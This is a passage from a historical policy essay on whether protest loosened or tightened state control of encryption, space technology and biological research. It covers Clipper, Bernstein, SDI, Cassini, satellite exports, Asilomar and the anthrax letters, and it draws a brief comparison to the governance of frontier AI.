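The second dispute began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to replace its encryption with a chip the NSA had designed. In return, the government promised to buy many of the devices, at more than $1,000 each. The Clinton administration announced the chip, known as Clipper, in April 1993.

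Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how the system, called key escrow, gave the government access to calls:

1. Each chip held a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave them to two separate agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting altered data), then encrypted the whole package with another key that all the chips shared.
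4. The chip sent this package ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call unless the package passed its check.
5. Investigators with legal authority recorded the package and the call. They opened the package with the shared key, read the serial number, and asked the two agencies for their parts of the permanent key. With these they could recover the temporary key and listen.

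No law required anyone to use Clipper. But companies could freely export products with key escrow, while exporting other strong encryption required a licence that officials generally refused to grant. The government was therefore using its control over exports to influence what companies sold at home.

### The campaign against Clipper

Critics asked why criminals would buy a telephone that the police had said they could tap. *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008) reproduces a 1994 *Time* article that lists other objections, including that foreign customers would not want equipment whose keys the United States held. The article also reports a poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps, and 80 per cent opposed the Clipper chip after the pollsters told them about it. Most had probably not thought about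 the chip before, so the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on how the pollsters described it.

More than 47,000 people signed an online petition against the plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility's *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan* called it the largest electronic petition to date. The government still made key escrow a federal standard in February 1994.

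That spring Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the system could not reliably enforce the escrow. The NSA had lent him a card with a similar chip and agreed that he could publish what he learned. He noticed that the receiving chip tested only the package's checksum, not whether the package contained a usable key. Because the checksum had 65,536 possible values, a user could try made-up packages and expect one to pass after about that many attempts. The user would then have the NSA's strong encryption, but the police would find nothing useful in the package.

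NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that key escrow had met its basic purpose. This was fair for ordinary users, who were unlikely to go to such trouble, but not for criminals with technical help. The search also took too long for most live calls, though not for email. Blaze's finding was still damaging because the government had asked the public to trust a secret design, and an outsider had found a serious flaw in it soon after getting access. AT&T was the only company to sell a full product based on Clipper.

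### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the export rules

Software was a harder problem for the government than telephones. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and former campaigner against nuclear weapons, gave away the program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let anyone with a personal computer use public-key encryption. He released it then because a Senate bill had proposed that makers of communications equipment should guarantee the government access. Someone posted PGP on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad.

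Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. In the meantime, MIT Press had published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not stop people from sending a printed book overseas, where a reader could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he would need a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech, and in December she ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

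By then President Clinton had moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list of weapons to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. His November 1996 order reduced military control more on paper than in practice. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a successor to key escrow. The Justice Department also gained a say in licences. In August 1997 Patel held that the new rules had the same constitutional fault as the old ones.

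In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. It objected that officials could refuse a licence without clear standards, firm deadlines or proper review by a judge. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court agreed and withdrew the decision. In September the White House announced that it would relax the rules.

The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online as long as they told the government where it was. The larger panel never decided Bernstein's case, so the case left no binding appeals court ruling that code is speech.

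### Did protest loosen the controls?

The evidence that protest loosened state control is strongest for the 1970s. Civilian encryption had little market then, so commercial pressure cannot easily explain why the NSA gave up the secrecy orders. The agency withdrew them within months of the publicity, and Inman linked its new internal checks to the two cases. But opponents already had allies inside the government. Two branches of the NSA had argued against the Nicolai order, and Justice Department lawyers were questioning the export rules. The wish to free American trade contributed at least as much as protest to the failure of Inman's draft law.

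Commercial interest mattered much more in the 1990s. Johnson cites a count from March 1994 of 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals because of export rules, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen them. France had far stricter laws, which limited the use of encryption at home as well as its export. In January 1999 it also announced a large relaxation, without an American-style campaign or a case like Bernstein's. This suggests that the growth of internet commerce would have weakened the American controls eventually.

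But commercial interest was not always enough to loosen export controls. American satellite makers also wanted easier exports, and in 1998 Congress responded to fears about China by returning satellites to the weapons list. A government can stop a satellite at a port, but once PGP was on computers abroad, an export ban mostly prevented Americans from selling something that foreigners could already get for free.

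The courts made the government's position harder to defend, and the appeals court ruling came only four months before the White House announced the change. That timing suggests the ruling may have contributed, but officials had already relaxed the rules in 1996 and 1998. The courts were also not entirely separate from public opposition, since Bernstein's lawsuit was a form of it. Protesters with no right to publish would have had much weaker grounds to sue.

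*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA itself came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s. The FBI did not change its position, and in 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress to require companies to build police access into encryption sold in the United States. Congress never did so. The opponents of state control therefore faced a divided state, while the Soviet threat that had justified many of the controls had gone.

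The opponents also made a security argument. In 1977 Hellman told Stanford's lawyer that inadequate commercial cryptography posed "an internal national security threat". The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cited an earlier academy finding that secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken American security. Both sides claimed to be protecting the nation, which made it harder for the NSA to securitize openness by presenting it as a threat to survival.

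The opponents probably achieved most by stopping the government from extending its control, first to research and then to the encryption people used at home. Trade and freely copied software contributed more than the opponents did to the later relaxation of the export rules. Neither the Meyer letter nor the Zimmermann investigation supports the second route, because officials were trying to limit the spread of encryption, not to protect it from its critics. Opposition to those efforts did not lead to tighter control.

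### What the state kept

The government kept its power to make inventions secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) counted 5,520 secrecy orders in force that September, the most since 1994, although the orders covered many technologies. Exporters of encryption must still follow rules on notification, reporting and sanctioned countries.

The NSA also kept looking for ways around encryption it could no longer restrict. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly influencing commercial products to make them easier to break. The documents also described efforts to influence international standards. A random-number generator in a federal standard came under suspicion because whoever had chosen certain numbers in its design could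 have predicted its output. NIST told people to stop using it. Opponents had won the public argument, but much of the state's work had moved to where journalists and legislators could seldom see it.

The argument over access continues. In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers worldwide had stored under its strongest cloud encryption. Apple stopped offering that protection to new British customers in February and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users. British law restricts what a company may say about such orders, so the public learned of both largely through leaks.

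American officials have partly moved the other way. In 2024, Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and reached some of their systems for lawful wiretaps. That December, officials from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency urged people to use encrypted communications. Inman had already changed his view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that, if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect companies' secrets.

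### Which conditions frontier AI shares

Downloadable AI models resemble published encryption code. A developer who posts a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot recall them, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP. Foreign developers also publish capable models, so strict American rules could again give business to rivals. In January 2025 President Biden's administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

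The legal parallel is weaker. In Bernstein's case, the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads an AI model's billions of weights this way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a scientific paper.

The equipment for building frontier models is much easier to control. Zimmermann wrote PGP on a personal computer, but training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The buildings that house these chips use enough electricity for a government to find them. A state could take control of these computing clusters even if it could do nothing about weights already online. It could also classify a new model before its developer published anything, whereas the NSA was usually reacting to work that other people had already read.

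Opponents of Clipper wanted the government to leave encryption alone, and software companies agreed with them, whereas many people who warn about advanced AI want the government to license, pause or ban it. Most of them are asking for civilian rules and public oversight, not secrecy, but officials who took control of AI could claim to be answering their concerns. Opposition to the state's own use of AI, for example for mass surveillance, is the closer parallel to the cryptography campaign.

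## Space: missile defence, plutonium probes and satellite exports

A government can divide control of a technology between civilian and security agencies. The United States did this with space in 1958, when it gave exploration and most science to a new civilian agency, NASA, and left military and intelligence work to the armed forces and the CIA.

The outcomes of later disputes about space varied widely. In March 1983, during a mass campaign against nuclear weapons, President Reagan announced a large military space research programme. In 1997 protesters tried to stop a civilian probe carrying plutonium, and the state took no new security powers in response. In 1999 the government began treating commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, although there had been no protest against them.

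### A civilian agency beside secret programmes

The armed forces set American priorities in space before NASA existed, according to Day's *Invitation to Struggle*, a history of civilian and military relations in the field. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and Congress began hearings the next month. Scientists pressed President Eisenhower for a civilian agency because they feared that the military would pay only for research it could use. *Time* reported that most of them accepted that defence had first claim on space research but strongly opposed giving the Pentagon the whole programme.

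In early February 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him of "great pressure" in Congress and elsewhere to move some space work out of the Defense Department. Eisenhower objected that defence came first and that a second organisation would duplicate effort, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He did not want to give in to pressure. But a memorandum by his staff secretary, Goodpaster (1958), records that a month later Killian recommended building a civilian agency around an existing aeronautics committee and leaving military projects to a Defense Department agency. Eisenhower approved the plan.

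The law he signed that July, reproduced in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), gave the civilian agency everything except work "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations and defence. The president would settle doubtful cases. NASA had to publish its results as widely as practicable, but it also had to pass discoveries of military value to the defence agencies.

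Meanwhile, on 7 February 1958, Eisenhower approved a much more secret programme, Corona, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film back to Earth. Because reporters had already linked the air force's satellite project to spying, he had the air force pretend to cancel the film-return part and secretly transferred it to the CIA, according to the NRO's official history, *CORONA*. The public knew the launches as Discoverer, supposedly a research programme. Corona's pictures showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer strategic missiles than Americans had feared. The government did not admit that it had an office for spy satellites until 1992, and it did not release the pictures until 1995.

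The scientists' lobbying probably helped to keep exploration out of military hands, but officials also wanted to present the American programme to the world as peaceful. According to the National Park Service, they hoped to reduce wasteful rivalry among the army, navy and air force as well. The separation was never complete, because NASA depended on military rockets for years. Still, it meant that legislators and journalists could examine the civilian half of the space programme while knowing almost nothing about the military half.

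### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, and several peace groups called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg made the proposal mutual and moderate because she thought no disarmament effort could succeed without middle-class voters. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign grew quickly after Reagan took office, increased military spending and spoke of a limited nuclear war in Europe. The campaign used petitions, referendums, lobbying and peaceful rallies.

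By early 1982 activists had collected about a million signatures, half of them in California, according to *The SDI*, Santese's (2023) study of the movement and missile defence. In a poll that March, 60 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze. In June a demonstration in New York drew perhaps a million people.

On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. That autumn, nine of the ten states and 34 of the 37 cities that held referendums on the freeze approved it. By the campaign's count, 11.6 million people voted for it and 7.9 million against. In December Congress withheld money to produce the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the campaign with the first defeat of a modern president over money for a major weapon.

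The House began debating a new freeze resolution on 16 March 1983. A week later Reagan went on television to propose research that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its aim was to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, largely with weapons based in space.

### Did the freeze campaign produce Star Wars?

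The White House had been working against the nuclear freeze movement for a year before the SDI speech. In the spring of 1982 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, set up a group to persuade frightened Americans that the president's policies were the best way to prevent nuclear war. The group wanted Reagan to show that he shared the public's fear. Santese sees the SDI speech as part of this effort because Reagan borrowed the movement's language and spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons.

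Frances FitzGerald makes the stronger case in *Way Out There in the Blue*, arguing that the administration conceived SDI in response to trouble at home, where Reagan's popularity was falling, Congress was resisting rearmament and the House was about to vote on the freeze. She sees the announcement as largely a rhetorical device for winning back the public and taking over part of the movement's appeal. Harvard Magazine's *Rush to Failure* (2000), a review of the book, quotes her view that American defence debates are often about "domestic politics, history, and mythology".

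Advisers' recollections partly support her. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, worried late in 1982 that the freeze was gaining support in Congress, that arms talks had stalled and that the Soviet Union might pull ahead in missiles. According to Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer*, he thought research on defence would win support from both parties and might be useful in negotiations. In a memoir reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, George Shultz, the secretary of state, later wrote that the speech provided "a potent argument" against the freeze. McFarlane's worry is better evidence of motive, because Shultz was describing the speech's effect and learned of the plan only shortly before Reagan spoke.

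But Reagan was interested in missile defence long before the campaign. As governor of California in 1967, he visited the physicist Edward Teller at the Livermore weapons laboratory and heard about defences against missiles. He disliked relying on the threat of mutual destruction, which he compared to two men pointing cocked pistols at each other. Fischer's *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* argues that SDI was consistent with Reagan's sincere wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. If so, he did not need to take that aim from the protesters.

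Teller also lobbied Reagan directly at a meeting on 14 September 1982, but his influence is easy to exaggerate. Clark's sceptical questions at the meeting weakened Teller's case, and the policy began to advance only when McFarlane found an ally in Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy.

The MX missile was a more immediate problem. Planners feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their silos, and they could not agree on where to put the MX. Most recently, the administration had proposed packing the silos so closely together that the first Soviet warheads to arrive would destroy the ones behind them when they exploded. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan.

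On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs met Reagan for lunch to discuss offensive weapons. Watkins proposed a major research effort on defence, McFarlane asked each of the others for his view, and nobody objected. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day describes a long discussion of the MX that led to the "super idea" of protecting people instead of avenging them. Reagan did not mention the freeze when he explained the idea.

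The MX deadlock was partly linked to the protest, because campaigners had helped turn Congress against the missile. But the basing plan would have been in trouble anyway, because most of the Joint Chiefs rejected it.

Jeffrey Knopf (2018), a political scientist who had worked in the movement, found a different effect. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* concludes that protest can put arms control on a government's agenda but has little influence on the details once negotiations begin. The freeze never became policy, but the campaign for it made the administration open talks with the Soviet Union earlier than it had intended, before finishing its build-up. Knopf also sees some evidence that the movement drew out Reagan's latent dislike of nuclear weapons. If so, his older views and the protest both contributed to the decision.

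The freeze campaign probably affected the timing and presentation of SDI more than the decision to do the research. McFarlane wanted to move slowly, while Reagan's political advisers wanted a large new idea for his next defence speech. Without the campaign, Reagan might have funded similar research with less publicity. The Soviet Union had no comparable movement, yet it already had missile defences around Moscow and was studying laser weapons.

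This case comes closer to the first route than the atomic scientists' campaign did. Reagan accepted that nuclear war threatened everyone and responded with a national military programme. But the state already owned nuclear weapons, so it did not take over the technology the campaign opposed. Instead, the programme extended military work into space, which the campaigners had not asked for. In 1984 the Defense Department centralised missile defence research under a new organisation. By the end of the century, the government had spent more than $60 billion without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media.

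The speech brought Reagan little immediate success in Congress. On 4 May the House passed a freeze resolution, weakened by amendments, by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. Congress released the MX money later in May, after a commission recommended using existing silos. Over the longer term, the movement found it hard to bring people onto the streets against SDI, because it was a research project. Gallup asked its last poll question about the freeze in September 1984, and Reagan won 49 states that November.

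Protest had earlier restrained missile defence. In the late 1960s residents of several American cities objected to plans for nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. President Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities in 1969, and in 1972 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that strictly limited such systems. The freeze campaigners later argued that SDI violated that treaty.

### The Cassini protests

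Cassini was a civilian probe bound for Saturn, where sunlight is about a hundredth as strong as on Earth, so NASA powered it with three generators that turned heat from decaying plutonium into electricity. The generators held about 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide, in a form unsuitable for bombs. Opponents feared that an accident could vaporize the plutonium and spread it through the atmosphere, either at launch or in August 1999, when the probe would swing past Earth to gain speed.

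The Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice held a daily vigil at Cape Canaveral, and supporters sent calls and letters to the White House. In Vermont, police arrested a protester who had locked himself to a senator's desk. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the launch site on 4 October 1997, according to an organiser's account (Gagnon, 2017). NASA had reason to resist a delay, because missing the mid-November deadline would have added at least two years to the voyage, at $60 million a year (Physics Today, 1997).

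The law already required NASA to study the environmental risks and invite public comment. It published its main study in 1995 and a supplement with newer accident analyses in June 1997. Because of the plutonium, the launch also needed White House approval, which the administration announced on 3 October. The protesters used this existing review process to make their case and then challenged the result in court.

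The coalition and a Hawaiian branch of the Green Party asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the launch, but the judge refused (*Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton*, 1997). The protest did not delay the launch, though wind and computer trouble pushed it back two days, to 15 October. Cassini passed Earth safely in 1999 and studied Saturn until 2017.

No official seems to have responded by classifying the probe's design or transferring it to the military. None of the conditions for either route was strong, because the opponents were overwhelmingly peaceful, they warned of an accident, and no rival stood to gain a weapon from the technology. NASA kept launching plutonium-powered civilian probes, including one to Pluto in 2006.

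The authorities may have watched some of the protesters. Animated Software's *Stop Cassini Newsletters*, an activist publication, later carried an allegation, citing the American Civil Liberties Union, that investigators had infiltrated a network opposed to nuclear power and weapons in space and checked its members' backgrounds. Even if this is true, the surveillance affected the critics and did not change who controlled the probes.

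### How satellites became munitions

Commercial satellites came under tighter control without a protest movement. Until 1992 the State Department licensed their export as munitions. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton then moved them in stages to the Commerce Department, which treated them as dual-use goods. American companies often launched satellites on Chinese rockets because of the low price.

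In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after take-off. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate launch failures, and critics accused them of helping China build better missiles. This became a political scandal in 1998, partly because Loral's chairman was a large donor to Clinton's party. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that the companies had harmed national security.

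Congress responded in the autumn of 1998 by ordering commercial satellites returned to the US Munitions List, against the administration's wishes. The change took effect on 15 March 1999. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rockets, although some in Congress blamed the looser satellite rules. The law also required Defense Department monitors at foreign launches. This was a limited form of militarization, because the armed forces gained more say over exports but companies kept their factories and commercial purpose.

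Manufacturers soon said the rules were ruining them. Mowry (2000), writing for the industry in *Common Ground*, reported that American companies had won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999 but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator. Other industry figures showed a smaller fall, from 73 per cent of the world market in 1998 to 62 per cent in 1999 and 52 per cent over the following three quarters. Official statistics showed that satellite exports fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999.

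These figures do not isolate the effect of the law. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change the shares sharply. Satellites also take years to build, and many of those exported in 1999 came from earlier orders. Mowry himself reported that manufacturing revenue had fallen worldwide since 1998. In 2008 CSIS described the growth of new foreign competitors, which would have reduced the American share whatever the export rules were.

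Some customers left because of the law. The Space Review reported that in 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual American supplier, mainly because it feared export restrictions. China developed its own satellite design and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The magazine estimated that lost Chinese orders cost the American economy $1.5 billion to $3 billion. The controls may therefore have encouraged the foreign capability that Congress wanted to hold back.

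Industry opposition eventually loosened the rules, but more slowly than it did for encryption, because only Congress could move satellites off the list. In 2011 the State and Defense departments reported that removing most communications satellites from it would not endanger national security. In late 2012 Congress passed a defence bill that restored the president's power to move them, and in May 2014 the administration published rules returning most commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department kept control of those with classified parts or especially sensitive capabilities, and Congress kept the ban on exports to China.

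## Biological research: from renounced weapons to biodefense

State control over biological research has both loosened and tightened since 1969, so outcomes can be compared within one field. The United States gave up its biological weapons amid growing protest over chemical ones. A few years later, alarm about genetic engineering led to published safety rules. Letters containing anthrax led to much tighter security in 2001. A long dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous led to a ban on federal funding in 2026.

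People in the field distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety measures protect people from accidents, for example by making researchers work behind airlocks. Biosecurity measures keep dangerous organisms, and knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would misuse them. Fear of misuse gives officials a stronger reason for secrecy than fear of accidents does, because publishing an experiment may help an attacker but does not make a laboratory accident more likely.

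### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

The US Army had run a secret biological weapons programme since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Chemical weapons drew more public attention than biological ones. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, after a nerve gas test went wrong. The next year the army planned to send trainloads of old chemical weapons across the country and sink them at sea. Opponents of the Vietnam War objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides there. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012).

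The protest helped put the subject on the government's agenda. Declassified documents collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon in May that a study was necessary because policy was uncertain and there was "increasing public concern". Kissinger (1969) then ordered the study in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* and asked that it cover public affairs as well as military uses.

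The reasons for giving up biological weapons in particular were mostly strategic. Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use to the United States. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks, and Laird wanted to keep only defensive research. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological warfare. According to Kissinger's notes for a meeting that autumn, in the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, only a defensive programme would leave the United States free to support the treaty.

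Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, doubts that the sheep deaths drove the decision. In *Biological warfare*, his review of a book by Ed Regis for Issues in Science and Technology, he finds it more plausible that defence planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that they could kill huge numbers of people. The United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from building them, because they offered little to a country with nuclear weapons but might offer a great deal to a poor one.

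Nixon announced his decision at Fort Detrick on 25 November 1969. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records that the United States renounced all biological warfare but kept its chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides. Yet the sheep, the trains and much of the anger over Vietnam had involved chemicals. If protest had determined the outcome, Nixon would have been more likely to give up chemical weapons than biological ones.

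Protest did make renunciation more attractive politically. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged him to publicise the decision widely so as to overcome public scepticism, and Nixon had Kissinger boast to White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. Congress responded more directly to the accidents. Six days before the announcement, a new safety law restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal chemical and biological agents.

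The renunciation was a security decision that reduced militarization. The army destroyed its weapons, and cancer researchers took over much of Fort Detrick. But the army kept a defensive laboratory there, and Nixon's order allowed research into offensive uses where needed to plan a defence. Some of the work remained classified. In 1975 the Church Committee revealed that the CIA had disobeyed the order by keeping a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax.

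### Asilomar and the Cambridge moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg eventually abandoned the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. People worried that this recombinant DNA might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one.

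Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking for a pause in some recombinant DNA research. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed that the work could resume under strict precautions.

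The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, which were graded on a separate scale of three levels. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

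Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, held public hearings in June and July 1976 and warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. The city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, a contemporary account by critics of the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

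According to Cambridge Day (2026), the council then gave the question to a board of residents. They included a nurse who was also a nun, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and unanimously recommended that the research continue under a stricter version of the NIH guidelines. The council made this law in February 1977. Vellucci had wanted a ban but voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff, and it set up a city committee to supervise them.

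Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. Congress considered several bills but enacted none. The biotechnology industry grew rapidly in Cambridge under the city's rules, and about 130 companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's committee, thinks its experience helped attract them, though he has an interest in saying so, and being close to Harvard and MIT surely mattered more.

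### Why recombinant DNA research stayed open

The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge ordinance were both safety measures. As in the first route, officials had accepted that the technology might be dangerous, but they did not classify it or give it to the armed forces.

One reason is that the research had no military sponsor in the United States. The NIH paid for most of it and could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, so the government already had a civilian way to control it. The army had recently lost its offensive programme and had no obvious claim to the work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing biological weapons, took effect a month after Asilomar.

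The field was also too open for secrecy to have much effect. The technique's inventors had published it, and researchers in several countries were using it. The scientists who raised the alarm had done so in a journal. In Cambridge, Nobel prizewinners argued on both sides, which made it hard for any official to claim that the matter should be left to a few experts with clearance.

The way people described the danger probably mattered too. Critics mostly feared an accident that would infect laboratory workers or their neighbours, and classifying experiments does not prevent accidents. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* how the conference organisers kept weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said that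 the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. A working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether forbidding any research would violate freedom of inquiry.

Cobb regards the omission as one of the most significant things about Asilomar. It left a real danger unexamined, but it may also have helped keep the research in civilian hands, because officials and voters heard a great deal about escaping bacteria and very little about what the Soviet Union might do with the same technique.

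The Soviet Union had begun a secret programme, called FERMENT, to apply recombinant DNA to weapons before the conference met. The technique came under military control there without any public campaign about it, while it stayed largely open in the United States, which had such a campaign. The two states differed in too many other ways for this to prove that protest protected openness, and American military interest also grew later. But the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that public alarm leads to military control.

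### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attacks began a week after the September 11 hijackings, and many people suspected foreign terrorists.

The FBI eventually traced the spores to a flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the defensive laboratory the army had kept at Fort Detrick. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before he could be charged. Prosecutors suggested that he had wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on for years. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask but could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

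The government tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens long before it had a suspect. It had begun regulating transfers of "select agents", a listed group of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, in 1997, after a man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post. Laws passed in October 2001 and June 2002 extended the controls to possession. Laboratories had to register any select agents they held, and the FBI had to check everyone with access to them. Congress barred some groups from access altogether, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the government said sponsored terrorism. Ayres had predicted similar vetting for workers who handled plutonium.

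Spending on civilian defence against biological attack rose from roughly half a billion dollars in 2001 to more than $7 billion in 2005. About a third of the 2005 figure was a multi-year fund for buying vaccines and drugs. NIH spending on biodefence research grew from around $50 million to more than $1.5 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five laboratories at the highest containment level before the attacks and 15 by 2007, including at least one still in planning. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the overall expansion.

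The select agent rules were mainly security measures, although they also required safety plans. The new laboratories had a security purpose but needed elaborate safety systems because of the dangerous pathogens they held. Most of the money went through civilian health agencies, and scientists could still publish their results, but secrecy increased. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the health secretary power to classify information, and the 2002 law exempted details of registered laboratories and their security from freedom of information requests.

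None of this was a response to protest, and it doesn't fit the second route either, because the attacker, if the FBI was right, worked in biodefense and wanted the field to expand. The new checks would probably not have stopped Ivins, who already had authorised access. The expansion also gave many more people the skills and materials he had. After the FBI named him, the government added continuing assessments of staff who worked with the most dangerous agents.

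Opposition mostly slowed the expansion. When Boston University won federal money in 2003 for a laboratory at the highest containment level, residents used lawsuits and public hearings to demand fuller studies of the risk. Builders finished the laboratory in 2008, but scientists did not begin work at the highest level until 2018. City health officials also had to approve the research, under a system of local control much like the one nearby Cambridge had created.

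### The attempt to withhold flu research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research because they give an organism new or stronger abilities. The NIH had funded both teams, hoping to learn which mutations health officials should look for in nature.

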